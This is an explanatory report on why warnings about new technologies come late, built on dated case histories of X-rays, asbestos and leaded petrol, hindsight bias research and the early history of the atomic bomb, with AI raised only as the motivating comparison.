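# Why warnings about the risks of new technologies often come too late

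## What counts as a late warning

Many technologies, including X-rays, asbestos and leaded petrol, have gone on harming people for decades after someone first warned of the harm. People now ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) will do the same. In this report, a warning is a statement that says a technology may cause harm, gives reasons, and reaches people who could act on it.

A warning is late if nobody notices or reports the harm in time. The harm may go unnoticed for years because it is slow to appear or because nobody looks for it. Someone may also notice it but keep quiet, or publish where no official will read about it. People also say a warning came "too late" when it was the response that was late, because scientists and officials did not believe the warning or took years to act on it. These problems need different remedies. Better monitoring reveals harms sooner, but it does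 not make officials act on reports they already have.

### Four dates

*Late lessons from early warnings*, published by the European Environment Agency in 2001, collects fourteen histories of hazards. The agency asked each contributor when the first credible scientific "early warning" appeared, what regulators and others then did or failed to do, what resulted, and what later decision-makers could learn. The questions about timing give four dates to look for in any case.

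The first credible warning is the earliest one based on evidence that a competent official of the time could have checked, such as a doctor's report that names the factory and the patients. A rumour does not count, even if it proves right. General scientific acceptance comes when most specialists in the field treat the harm as established. Because opinion shifts over years, a range of dates is often more accurate than a single date. The first binding control is the first law, regulation or order that someone can enforce, which excludes voluntary codes and official advice. Effective control ends or nearly ends the harmful exposure. It often comes long after the first binding control, because early rules tend to be weak or to cover only some of the people at risk.

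The years from the first credible warning to the first binding control are the response lag.

### An invented solvent

A hypothetical degreasing solvent goes on sale in 1950. It damages the liver, but about six years pass between exposure and visible illness. In 1958 a works doctor writes to the labour ministry about seven sick men at one plant, giving their names, duties and dates of employment. Larger studies follow, and by 1971 the standard textbooks list the solvent as a cause of liver disease. In 1976 the ministry limits the amount of vapour allowed in the air of large factories. Small workshops, where most of the exposure now happens, carry on as before until a ban on sales in 1990.

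| Year | Event | Years since the first credible warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | The solvent goes on sale | −8 |
| 1958 | The doctor's letter: first credible warning | 0 |
| 1971 | The textbooks list the disease: general scientific acceptance | 13 |
| 1976 | The vapour limit: first binding control | 18 |
| 1990 | The ban on sales: effective control | 32 |

In this case the response was delayed far more than the warning. The response lag, from the warning in 1958 to the first rule in 1976, was 18 years. Specialists took 13 years to agree, and another five passed before there was a rule. A rule that worked came 14 years after the first one, so the workers waited 32 years in all. The warning came eight years after the first sale, but for six of those years there were no patients to count. Doctors might be blamed for the other two, though a test on animals before 1950 might have prevented the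 whole eight-year delay.

The 13 years before acceptance may have been only partly a scientific delay. If the manufacturer refused to open its medical records, or the ministry paid for no studies, then people who had reasons not to find out caused part of the delay.

The choice of starting point can change the result even more. Suppose that a worker wrote to a newspaper in 1953 to say that the substance was making men ill, without naming a plant or a patient. Counting from his letter lengthens the response lag to 23 years. Someone who accepts only a study with a comparison group might start from 1965 and get 11. The same history can therefore yield a lag of 11, 18 or 23 years, and a writer who wants to prove or excuse negligence can pick whichever figure helps. Asking what an official could have checked narrows the choice. An inspector could have visited the doctor's plant in 1958, but would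 not have known from the newspaper letter which plant to visit.

The dates do not always fall in this order. The London physician John Snow argued in an 1849 pamphlet that contaminated water spreads cholera. In 1854 the disease killed about 500 people in one London parish in ten days, and Snow found that nearly all of the 83 who had died in the Golden Square area by 5 September had drawn water from a single pump in Broad Street. On 7 September he recommended its removal, and the authorities took off the handle the next day. They acted even though the Royal College of Physicians had rejected his theory as "untenable" and the General Board of Health saw no reason to adopt it. The biological mechanism remained unknown until Robert Koch announced his discovery of the cholera vibrio in 1884.

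Snow is a model of action on incomplete evidence, as the European Environment Agency says, but his case was easy. If he had been wrong, the harm would have been some angry residents who had to fetch their water elsewhere, and the outbreak was already declining when the pump handle was removed. An official deciding whether to close an industry on evidence of the same quality faces a much harder choice.

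### Errors, latency and entrenchment

A missed warning is a sound warning that nobody acted on in time. Risk specialists call this a false negative, and the solvent doctor's letter is an example. A false alarm, or false positive, is a warning of a harm that later evidence shows did not exist. Officials can always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If they acted on every letter, they would miss no sound warnings, but they would also take many harmless products off the market.

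Latency is the time between exposure to a hazard and visible harm. It was hours for cholera and decades for asbestos. A long latency delays the warning, and people keep falling ill after controls have stopped the exposure. If a solvent caused illness after six years, someone who last used it in 1990 might fall ill in 1996.

Entrenchment is the build-up of investment, habits, other technologies and interests that depend on a technology and make it hard to change. By 1976 the solvent's buyers own machines that work only with it, and its makers have a trade association. The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) attributes delay partly to strong opposition from the corporate and scientific establishments of the day, and to institutions' tendency to favour the status quo and the short term. Entrenchment is one half of the "dilemma of control"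 that David Collingridge set out in 1980.

The precautionary principle is the rule that lack of full scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to postpone protection against serious harm. It took shape in West Germany in the 1970s, as scientists and policymakers tried to work out why forests were dying, and the Rio Declaration of 1992 extended it to the environment as a whole. The German version called for measures whose costs were in proportion to their likely benefits, and the Rio version called for cost-effective ones. The principle therefore rules out uncertainty alone as a reason to wait, but it does not specify how much evidence is enough to justify acting.

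### How hindsight picks out the right warning

Suppose that the ministry received 60 letters like the doctor's in 1958, each about a different chemical, and that five of them proved right. The official saw all 60, but a historian who starts from the liver patients and works back through the archive finds only one, which makes the official look negligent. If the ministry had restricted all 60 chemicals, 55 of the restrictions would have been needless. The official can still be faulted for not sending an inspector to the 60 plants, but not simply for failing to act on a letter that turned out to be right.

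The historian Roberta Wohlstetter made the same point about the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. She wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but obscure and open to conflicting readings before it. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper, quotes her and tests the idea. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible endings. One group estimated the probability of each ending from the account alone. Four other groups read the same account, each with a different ending added as fact, so three of the four were told something false.

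In one set of students, those who weren't told the ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8 per cent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2 per cent. In all 24 comparisons in the experiment, people rated an ending as more likely when they were told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The odds shifted most for endings that had seemed unlikely beforehand, as most disasters do.

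The students also weighed the clues differently. According to one line in the account, the British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of importance, students who did not know the ending rated that line 4.28. Those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11.

Trying to set aside their knowledge of the ending did not help students much. When Fischhoff asked new students to answer as if they had not known the ending, they still gave it a higher probability than uninformed students had in 13 of 16 cases. He asked another class to guess how uninformed students elsewhere had answered, which is close to what people do when they judge an official who died long ago. In 14 of 16 cases, those who knew an ending guessed a higher probability for it than those who did not.

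Hindsight bias is probably real but modest. Most of Fischhoff's groups had about 20 members, and later results are weaker. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work. The 2021 attempt, with 890 participants, succeeded, but those from 2024 and 2025 failed.

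Mental discipline alone can't help the historian with the single letter, because he never saw the other 59. He started from the patients, and the European Environment Agency did much the same when it chose its cases from hazards whose effects were already well established. The agency rightly asked that conclusions rest on "the spirit of the times" and not on hindsight, but meeting that standard requires going back to find the other warnings made at the time. Someone who skips that step will also expect the next real warning to stand out. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) warns that people who see no surprises in the past may face many in the future.

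### When a warning works

If the ministry had banned the solvent in 1959, a year after the doctor's letter, a few more workers would have fallen ill over the next six years, and then the cases would have stopped. Nobody would have paid for large studies of a product that had left the market, so the textbooks would never have mentioned it. A reviewer in 1990 would have found that the state had banned a useful solvent because of a few patients at one plant, and he would have classified the case as a false alarm.

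The doctor's letter has become a self-defeating prophecy, a warning that prompts action, prevents the harm and so looks mistaken afterwards. The sociologist Robert Merton described predictions of this kind in 1936. According to Econlib, an economics website, warnings that population growth would lead to mass starvation, for example, helped to spur the advances in farming that made starvation unlikely. It is hard to say how much the warnings helped, since plant breeders had other reasons to want bigger harvests.

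*Technology philosophy and faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes the philosopher Hans Jonas, who called it "the height of injustice" to deride alarmists later because things had not turned out so badly. He was right about, say, a doctor whose warning gets a harmful solvent banned before it makes workers ill. But someone who predicted a disaster that was never coming can use the same defence and claim credit for its absence. Comparison with a neighbouring country that kept using the solvent can distinguish the two cases. If workers there fell ill, the ban was justified; if they stayed healthy, the warning was probably a false alarm. People still make this kind of comparison when they argue about the Year 2000 software bug.

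Officials may also get little credit for preventing harm. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared data on natural disasters and government spending with election returns. They found that voters rewarded the US president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness, even though a dollar of preparedness avoided about $15 in damage by their estimate. By contrast, Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports newer research finding that Americans do vote for candidates who put prevention ahead of relief. The newer research also faults a much-cited earlier study for inferring what voters want from election results without asking them. In a 2023 survey that did ask, the median respondent split $100 million almost evenly, with 52 per cent for relief and 48 per cent for preparedness.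 Both findings could be true, because a voter can favour flood defences and still not notice, on election day, that they prevented a flood.

Hindsight makes ignored warnings look clearer than they were, and warnings that worked tend to drop out of the record. Both distortions make societies look slower than they have been, so we need to test case by case the belief that warnings come too late. For each technology, the dates should show whether the warning or the response was late. Some lags were short, and what shortened them is a more useful question. AI is harder to place because people warned about it decades before there was much to regulate, and the gravest harms they predicted have not occurred. The comparison therefore has to test whether AI resembles the older cases at all.

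## From 1896: X-rays, asbestos and leaded petrol

### X-rays

People reported injuries from X-rays within months of Wilhelm Röntgen discovering them in 1895. In 1896 Thomas Edison noticed that the rays hurt the eyes, and he warned others against overexposure. The warning came too late for his assistant, Clarence Dally, who developed severe burns, lost an arm and died in 1904. The American physicist Elihu Thomson also published a warning, after badly damaging his little finger by holding it in the beam over several days.

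Some doctors blamed the burns on static electricity or on unusually sensitive patients, according to Lambert's chapter *Radiation* in *Late lessons from early warnings*. Others soon called for precautions. As Malone recounts, Wolfram Fuchs of Chicago advised people in 1896 to keep exposures short. John Dennis, a New York journalist, campaigned in 1899 for the state to license radiologists. William Rollins, a Boston dentist, published more than 200 papers between 1900 and 1904 urging doctors to cut the dose. He considered an X-ray tube's shielding adequate if a photographic plate left outside it did not fog in seven minutes.

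The people who used X-rays were among the first to be hurt by them, and they could see the damage on their own hands, so they had a reason to act without waiting for a law. *Evolution of radiation protection for medical workers* (2020) dates the first simple precautions to within a decade or two of the discovery, and the German Radiological Society published voluntary rules in 1913. But burns appear soon after exposure, while cancer takes years, and scientists in the 1920s proposed limits that were fractions of the dose that reddens the skin. A 1925 proposal would have allowed about 700 millisieverts a year, compared with today's limit of 20 for workers. By 1934, more than 200 radiologists had reportedly died of cancers that their colleagues attributed to radiation.

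Patients and customers had no control over the dose, and they waited longer for protection. According to Lambert, nearly every shoe shop in the 1940s and 1950s had an X-ray machine for fitting children's shoes. Rollins had warned against X-raying pregnant women, and in 1958 the epidemiologist Alice Stewart linked the practice to leukaemia in their children. Most doctors did not accept her finding until the 1970s. Britain had no binding rules on radiation safety until 1961 and none on doses to patients until 1988.

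### Asbestos before 1931

Asbestos workers, unlike radiologists, could not change their own working conditions. Mining of white asbestos began at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from it. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, named asbestos work as one of four dusty occupations that were plainly dangerous. She cited cases of lung damage that doctors had attributed to the work. The government's medical inspector had also examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles like glass.

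The European Environment Agency counts Deane's report as the first clear and credible warning about asbestos. A competent official could have checked it, since she named the trade and the injury, and the medical inspector's microscope was in the same department. She picked out only four trades that year, so the warning was not buried in a long list. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos*, another chapter of the same collection, that nobody refuted Deane or the two women inspectors who made similar observations in 1909 and 1910. Their remarks circulated widely among politicians and policymakers, who ignored them, perhaps partly because the inspectors were not doctors.

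Deane also explained why a casual visit to a factory would mislead. Every unhealthy trade has some veteran workers who seem to thrive, because the others have left or died. Only a comparison of death rates would show the harm, and she said inspectors had neither the time nor the opportunity to make one. Gee encountered the same mistake in the 1980s, when he toured British asbestos plants as a union adviser. Workers cited the pensioners who still came to the annual party as a sign that the work was safe.

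In 1899 Montague Murray, a London doctor, saw a 33-year-old patient who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years, the first ten of them in the carding room, where machines comb out the fibre. The man said that ten people were working there when he arrived and that he was the only one still alive. Murray described the case in 1906 to a government inquiry into compensation for industrial diseases, and admitted that he had only the patient's word for the deaths. He added that factories were now said to take considerable trouble to control dust, so workers were less likely to fall ill than before. The inquiry did not include asbestos disease in its list of diseases eligible for compensation.

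Officials could have looked for records of nine deaths among the staff of one factory room, but nobody did. Nobody examined the people who still worked there either.

Gee and Greenberg accuse Murray of treating "no evidence of harm" as if it were "evidence of no harm". The charge seems a little harsh, since he had brought the case forward himself and was guessing that conditions had improved. It fits the inquiry better. A lack of evidence counts in a product's favour only if somebody has looked in a way that would have found the harm. If doctors had followed a thousand asbestos workers for thirty years and found no extra deaths, that would have been good evidence of safety, but in 1906 nobody had followed any workers in this way.

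In 1906 a French factory inspector named Auribault reported about 50 deaths among women who worked in asbestos textiles. He included designs for equipment to catch the dust at its source. French officials largely ignored him, and France banned asbestos 91 years later.

After experiments on rats in 1911, Britain's Factory Department pressed for exhaust ventilation in the dustiest processes, but its inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to justify doing more. By 1918, however, insurance companies in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers because they assumed that the work was injurious. The insurers probably knew little that the British inspectors did not, but unlike the Factory Department, they had to pay claims if they wrongly assumed that a job was safe.

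The first inquest on an asbestos worker, Nellie Kershaw of Rochdale, took place in 1924. Her doctor blamed asbestos poisoning and said he saw ten or twelve such cases a year. A pathologist published the case in the *British Medical Journal*. After more reports in 1928, the government ordered a proper study. E. R. A. Merewether, a medical inspector, and C. W. Price, a factory inspector, examined 363 workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in about a quarter of them. None of those employed for less than four years had it, but 66 per cent of those employed for twenty years or more did. The true figures were probably higher, because the two men examined only people still well enough to work.

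The world's first regulations to control asbestos dust followed in 1931, a year after Merewether and Price reported and 33 years after Deane's warning. For most of those years nobody counted the sick, although doctors in 1906 could have used the same methods as Merewether and Price. In a book published posthumously in 1934, Thomas Legge, the former chief medical inspector of factories, wrote that the opportunities to discover and prevent the disease "were badly missed".

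The new rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, so they left out insulation workers and others who handled the finished product. Inspectors barely enforced them even in the factories, bringing only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

### Asbestos and cancer

Doctors in the United States, Germany and Britain began to report lung cancer in asbestos workers in the 1930s. The German authorities accepted in 1938 that asbestos was the cause, and made the cancer eligible for compensation in 1943. Britain did not compensate patients until the 1980s, and then only if they also had asbestosis. Lung cancer was still fairly rare at the time of the German decision, which made clusters easier to see. Smoking later made them much harder to see. By one estimate, asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by five, smoking alone by ten, and the two together by more than fifty.

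In 1932 Ronald Tage, a freelance investigator, told the Trades Union Congress about three asbestosis patients at one London company who also had cancer. The congress's medical adviser was Thomas Legge, who expressed regret in his book about the missed opportunities. Legge suggested paying Tage a small fee to be "quit of" him.

Asbestos manufacturers held much of the evidence, including two unpublished American reports of extra respiratory cancers in mice. At Turner Brothers, the big Rochdale firm, three internal investigations found no sign of lung cancer, but the company doctor admitted that his knowledge of statistics was "nil". In 1953 the firm brought in an independent epidemiologist, Richard Doll. He found that workers with twenty or more years of exposure had ten times the general population's risk of lung cancer. The directors tried to suppress the result, but Doll published it in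 1955.

Even after the result was published, the company could argue that the factory's air had improved since the 1931 rules, and it had. Lung cancer typically appears 20 to 25 years after the first exposure to asbestos, so most of the men whose deaths Doll counted had worked in the factory before those rules. Few people had yet worked in the cleaner air long enough to show whether it was safe.

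Suppose a factory cuts its dust in 1931 and again in 1951. The first people to start work after the 1931 improvement would begin to develop lung cancer in the early 1950s. The owner could then reply that the old air had made them ill, and that nobody had fallen ill from the air of 1951. That would remain true until the 1970s, whether or not the new air was safe. Gee and Greenberg call this wait for evidence, which restarts with each improvement, the "latency lacuna". Murray's remark to the 1906 inquiry is an early example. In 1964 researchers who had followed the later health of Doll's group suggested that the hazards to life in the regulated parts of the factory might have been "completely eliminated".

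Gee and Greenberg would treat current exposure to a known carcinogen as unsafe until there is good evidence that it is safe. They accept that this would sometimes mean restricting something harmless. The assumption was modest for asbestos, since lower doses of a dust that had already killed people were unlikely to be wholly safe.

Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, took even longer to appear, about 40 years after exposure to asbestos. It is normally very rare and usually fatal within a year. In 1955 a doctor named Sleggs noticed several cases around the asbestos mines of South Africa and sent some to a pathologist, J. C. Wagner. The two men toured the mining areas, asking families and workmates where the dead had spent their lives. They found exposure to asbestos in all but two of 47 cases. Some of those exposed had played on the waste dumps as children. Wagner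 published the findings in 1960. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the cancer.

In the United States, Irving Selikoff found asbestos diseases in 15 of 17 patients from one plant, but the company refused to let him see its records. He turned to trade union records instead, which led him to the workers who installed insulation. Of 392 with at least twenty years of exposure, 339 had asbestosis, and their lung cancer rate was seven times the normal rate. His 1964 results showed that insulation workers were at even greater risk than the factory workers most researchers had studied. Manufacturers had at least put fans in their factories, but insulation workers cut and fitted the material wherever they were working. Julian Peto, who studied asbestos cancers, later called the focus on factories a "stupid mistake".

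Asbestos also harmed people who had never worked with it. Between 1966 and 1973, a medical student and trainee at the Middlesex Hospital in London used tunnels where pipe insulation was shedding blue asbestos. He became a surgeon and died of mesothelioma at 47. By 1964, two years before he first used the tunnels, most experts had accepted that asbestos caused the disease.

Britain rewrote its asbestos rules in 1969, but set the new dust limit without considering cancer. Peto later told a government inquiry that one worker in ten would get asbestosis at that level. The inquiry reported in 1979, but ministers implemented its recommendations only after a 1982 television documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old woman with mesothelioma who had worked at an asbestos plant for a few months. Doll criticised the programme as unscientific and emotional. France banned all asbestos in 1997, and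 a British ban took effect in 1999.

Asbestos had respectable defenders through much of this period. In 1967 *The Lancet*, a medical journal, argued that a total ban would be ludicrous because asbestos could save more lives than it endangered. Asbestos did prevent fires. According to a 1919 estimate, theatre fires killed 2,216 people worldwide in the 1870s and 1880s, and asbestos could have prevented nearly all of those deaths. But by the mid-1990s asbestos cancers were killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain alone. Asbestos was also easier to replace than the journal supposed, since many American oil refineries had used mineral wool in the 1940s and 1950s. Gee and Greenberg blame the slow spread of substitutes partly on the industry's cartels and partly on the price of asbestos, which did not include the cost of the illness it caused.

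A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that if the Dutch had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993, about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims would have been spared. Greenpeace was not neutral, but a large reduction in victims is plausible because asbestos diseases take so long to appear.

Deane and Murray had warned of damaged lungs, but neither could have known about mesothelioma. The warning about this disease, the deadliest effect of asbestos, came late, some 80 years after mining began. Yet dust control strict enough to prevent asbestosis would also have reduced the cancers, so officials could have prevented much of the worst harm without foreseeing it.

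### Leaded petrol

American officials heard about the danger of leaded petrol before motorists could buy it. General Motors wanted more efficient engines that compressed their fuel more, but ordinary petrol ignited too early in them and made them "knock". In 1921 the company's chemist Thomas Midgley discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor, warned the US Public Health Service of a "serious menace to the public health", because lead dust would probably linger at ground level in busy streets. According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, then asked the chairman of General Motors whether the company had considered the public's health. Midgley replied that it had given the question very serious thought, "although no actual experimental data has been taken",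 and that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead.

General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test the additive on animals. The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners set up to make the additive, had the right to comment on and approve the drafts. The bureau used "ethyl" in place of "lead" in its internal letters.

The workers who made the additive were the first to suffer. In October 1924, five men at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within days of one another after hallucinations and violent paranoia, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. At least six more had died at two other sites. Workers at DuPont's plant called it "the house of butterflies" because so many of them hallucinated insects. New York banned the sale of leaded petrol. At almost the same time, the Bureau of Mines announced that its animal tests showed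 no danger to the public. Leading public health scientists replied that the tests had used too few animals for too short a time.

The World, a New York newspaper, credited such criticism, particularly from the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, for the government's next step, a conference that Cumming held in Washington on 20 May 1925. Cumming admitted in his opening remarks, recorded in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925), that he had few powers. No federal law allowed his service to control the shipment of such a substance between states, even if it proved harmful. Henderson thought this gap in the law was more important than leaded petrol itself. He pointed out that the law would already protect people from petrol if it were a food.

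Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati toxicologist who spoke for the industry, described his own experiments. He had dripped leaded petrol on the shaved bellies of guinea pigs twice a week and left others untreated for comparison. When he killed some of each, the untreated animals had almost as much lead in their bodies as the treated ones. He had kept them all in a room that also held old tetraethyl lead cans, and dust from the cans had got into everything. Kehoe conceded that the experiment could therefore not show how much lead the animals had absorbed from the petrol, but he still thought it significant that none of them showed signs of poisoning. He had also treated two monkeys, but had no untreated ones left to compare them with, because one had died of pneumonia and the other had escaped.

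The delegates disagreed about who had the burden of proof. Henderson and his allies wanted the makers to show that leaded petrol was safe before selling it. Kehoe and the industry saw no case for restricting it, because nobody had shown that it harmed the public. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, said that if leaded petrol were dangerous, 27 months of public use ought to have produced some poisonings. He was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, and had written privately a week earlier that he shared some of the critics' worries.

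Neither side could meet the other's demand. Henderson had earlier asked for "absolute proof" that there was no danger, which nobody could give for any product. But Kehoe's rule had a worse flaw, because it let the industry keep selling until critics proved harm. This gave the industry a reason not to look for harm, and the industry was paying for the research. Lead also accumulates slowly in the body, so 27 months could reveal very little. Henderson predicted that poisoning would come on so insidiously that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

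The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales while a committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 garage workers, drivers and factory workers. LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead* notes that most of the service-station workers seemed healthy. Many had "stippled" blood cells, with specks that are a sign of lead, but the examiners did not take this as a warning, and they had no test for lead in the blood. In 1926 the committee found "no good grounds" for a ban. It also wrote that longer exposure might yet cause chronic disease, and asked for public money to continue the studies.

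This was a sensible compromise between Henderson and Kehoe, but it depended on studies that the Public Health Service never did. For the next 40 years, according to Needleman and Gee, the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors carried out and paid for all the research on tetraethyl lead. Kovarik (2005) describes in *ETHYL* how the industry financed scientists who were willing to support it, an early example of organised doubt. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered rival firms to stop calling leaded petrol dangerous. By then at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained lead, and such wide use made it harder to remove.

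The industry had known of another way to stop the knocking. In October 1921 Midgley drove a car running on 30 per cent alcohol fuel to an engineers' meeting, and praised the fuel as clean. But alcohol made from farm waste would have cost two dollars a gallon, and it looked less profitable. By April 1925 he and his superior Charles Kettering were saying that there was no known alternative to tetraethyl lead.

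Kehoe became the leading authority on lead, and repeated the mistake he had made with the guinea pigs. He compared men who handled tetraethyl lead with other men in the same plant, found lead in both groups and concluded that a certain amount was natural and harmless. When critics objected that the other men had breathed the fumes too, he tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City. He found lead in them as well, and in their food and utensils, and took this as confirmation. But the farmers were also contaminated, so comparing the workers with them could not show what lead does to people.

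U.S. Public Health Service records show that when the agency was considering a higher limit for lead in petrol in 1959, the main documents its advisers had included the 1925 conference proceedings and the committee's 1926 report. The makers were frank about the additive's toxicity when they had to be. A British chemist who asked for a sample told The Independent that they warned him he would have to take up the floor if he spilled any. They also wanted no publicity, in case people asked why it was in petrol.

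Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had measured the age of the Earth, challenged Kehoe. Stray lead had kept spoiling his samples until he learned to keep it out, and he went on to measure how much lead there had been before industry. In a 1965 paper he argued that modern people carried a hundred or more times the natural amount of lead, and that the level Kehoe called normal was only typical. Kehoe, asked to review the paper, recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. After the Ethyl Corporation failed to win Patterson over with research money, he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

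Engineering did as much as medicine to end leaded petrol. After the Clean Air Act of 1970, General Motors, which had sold its stake in Ethyl in 1962, decided to fit its cars with catalytic converters. These clean exhaust gases, but lead ruins them. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in all petrol on health grounds. Ethyl and DuPont sued, arguing that lead in the air had not poisoned anyone. They won at first but lost on appeal in 1976, when the court held that regulation under the Clean Air Act should come before the harm and ideally prevent it. The decision ended Kehoe's rule in American air pollution law, half a century after the conference.

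The best-known evidence of harm to children came only after that ruling. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported on a study that had collected milk teeth from more than 2,000 children. Those with more lead in their teeth scored about five IQ points lower on average. Lowering a whole population's scores by five points roughly doubles the number of severely handicapped children and halves the number of exceptionally gifted ones, though the industry called the difference small. Needleman co-wrote the chapter that describes this work and the industry's attacks on him, so he is not a neutral source. But other researchers later combined seven studies and found that IQ fell by about six points as lead in the blood rose from under 1 to 10 micrograms per decilitre.

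The average blood lead level of American children fell from 13.7 micrograms in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. *Lead in petrol* (1990) describes falling blood lead as closely correlated with the declining use of lead in petrol. The Nation (2000) estimated that about 68 million young American children had toxic exposures to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987, but this is a journalist's extrapolation and depends on what level counts as toxic.

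West Germany limited lead in petrol in 1972 and tightened the limit in 1976. Britain, which had Europe's largest factory for the additive, was slower. In 1983, after a strong public campaign and shortly before an election, ministers took half an hour to accept an official recommendation of lead-free petrol. West Germany backed the British in Brussels because it wanted catalytic converters to protect its forests. The United States completed its phase-out in 1995, and nearly all of western Europe had done so by 2000. Elsewhere the additive's makers resisted the phase-out, and in 2010 a court convicted two former executives of the British producer of bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

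### Dates and lags

The table below gives national rules in one country for each case. New York's 1924 ban on leaded petrol was binding and came only two years after Clark's warning, but it was local. The 65 years for X-rays overstate the delay for radiologists, who had voluntary protection long before 1961. No single year marks effective control of X-rays. In 1990 British advisers still judged a fifth of medical X-rays unhelpful and thought hospitals could avoid nearly half of the total dose to patients.

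Officials had a usable warning within a few years of the first use of X-rays, within two decades for asbestos and before leaded petrol first went on sale. The European Environment Agency concluded from its case histories that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information. In these three cases the two problems were hard to separate, because for decades governments chose not to fund the studies that would have settled how dangerous these technologies were.

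| | X-rays (Britain) | Asbestos (Britain) | Leaded petrol (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1895, discovery | 1879, mining in Canada | 1923, first sales |
| First credible warning | 1896, Edison and others | 1898, Deane | 1922, Clark |
| Scientific acceptance | Burns by the early 1900s; cancer risk at any dose from 1949 | Asbestosis by 1930; mesothelioma by 1964 | Harm at low doses from the late 1970s |
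| First binding national control | 1961 | 1931 | 1973, upheld in 1976 |
| Response lag | 65 years | 33 years | 51 years |
| Effective control | Gradual, with no clear date | 1999 | 1995 |
| First credible warning to effective control | No clear figure | 101 years | 73 years |

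## 1914 to 1946: the atomic bomb

Most of the people who warned about asbestos and leaded petrol were inspectors, doctors and professors with no stake in those industries. The physicists who first understood the danger of an atomic bomb also built it, and some of them had urged their governments to start the work.

### Wells and Szilard

A novelist described the atomic bomb before any physicist took the idea seriously. The chemist Frederick Soddy lectured on radioactivity in Glasgow in 1908. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Listening to the Dolphins*, H. G. Wells dropped his other projects after reading the published lectures. In *The World Set Free*, Wells (1914) imagined that a man might carry in his hand enough energy to light a city for a year. In the novel, atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war in 1956, and the survivors set up a world government. An official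 who read it in 1914 could not have checked whether the danger was real, because nobody knew how to release the energy.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read the book in Berlin in 1932. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalled that it greatly impressed him but that he took it for fiction. The next year he fled Germany for London, where he read in a newspaper that Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed industrial atomic power as "moonshine". Szilard was still thinking about this when he crossed a street and saw how atomic power might work. If a neutron, an uncharged particle from an atom's nucleus, split an atom and released two more neutrons, those two could split two more atoms, the next four could split four, and so on. After about 80 doublings, this chain reaction would have split as many atoms as there are in a kilogram of uranium.

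Szilard credited Wells with showing him what a chain reaction would mean. When he applied for a patent on the idea in 1934, he assigned it to the British Admiralty because that was the only way to keep it secret. He did not credit the novel with inspiring the physics, and the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* traces his thinking to conversations about how mankind might leave the Earth.

Historians doubt that the idea arrived as neatly as Szilard remembered more than 25 years later. They dispute the date of the walk, and Chemistry World's *Triggering a nuclear chain reaction* credits the idea to an exchange between disciplines. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) notes that the patent was also partly wrong. Szilard had no element that would behave as he needed. His first candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because the published mass of helium was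 wrong.

Szilard could not interest other physicists, and he failed to raise £2,000 to test the elements one by one. His colleagues had fair reasons for doubt in 1934, so it is hardly fair to call this a missed warning. Szilard himself gave up, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Within weeks he heard that the Berlin chemist Otto Hahn had split uranium with neutrons, and he sent a telegram to reinstate it.

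### Secrecy and the fear of Germany

If splitting uranium released spare neutrons, a bomb might be possible, and Szilard wanted physicists to keep any such finding from Germany. Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" He thought the possibility remote. When his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

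Szilard thought he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while to Szilard it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions. Henderson and Kehoe had disagreed about leaded petrol in much the same way, but a mistake about uranium could do far more harm.

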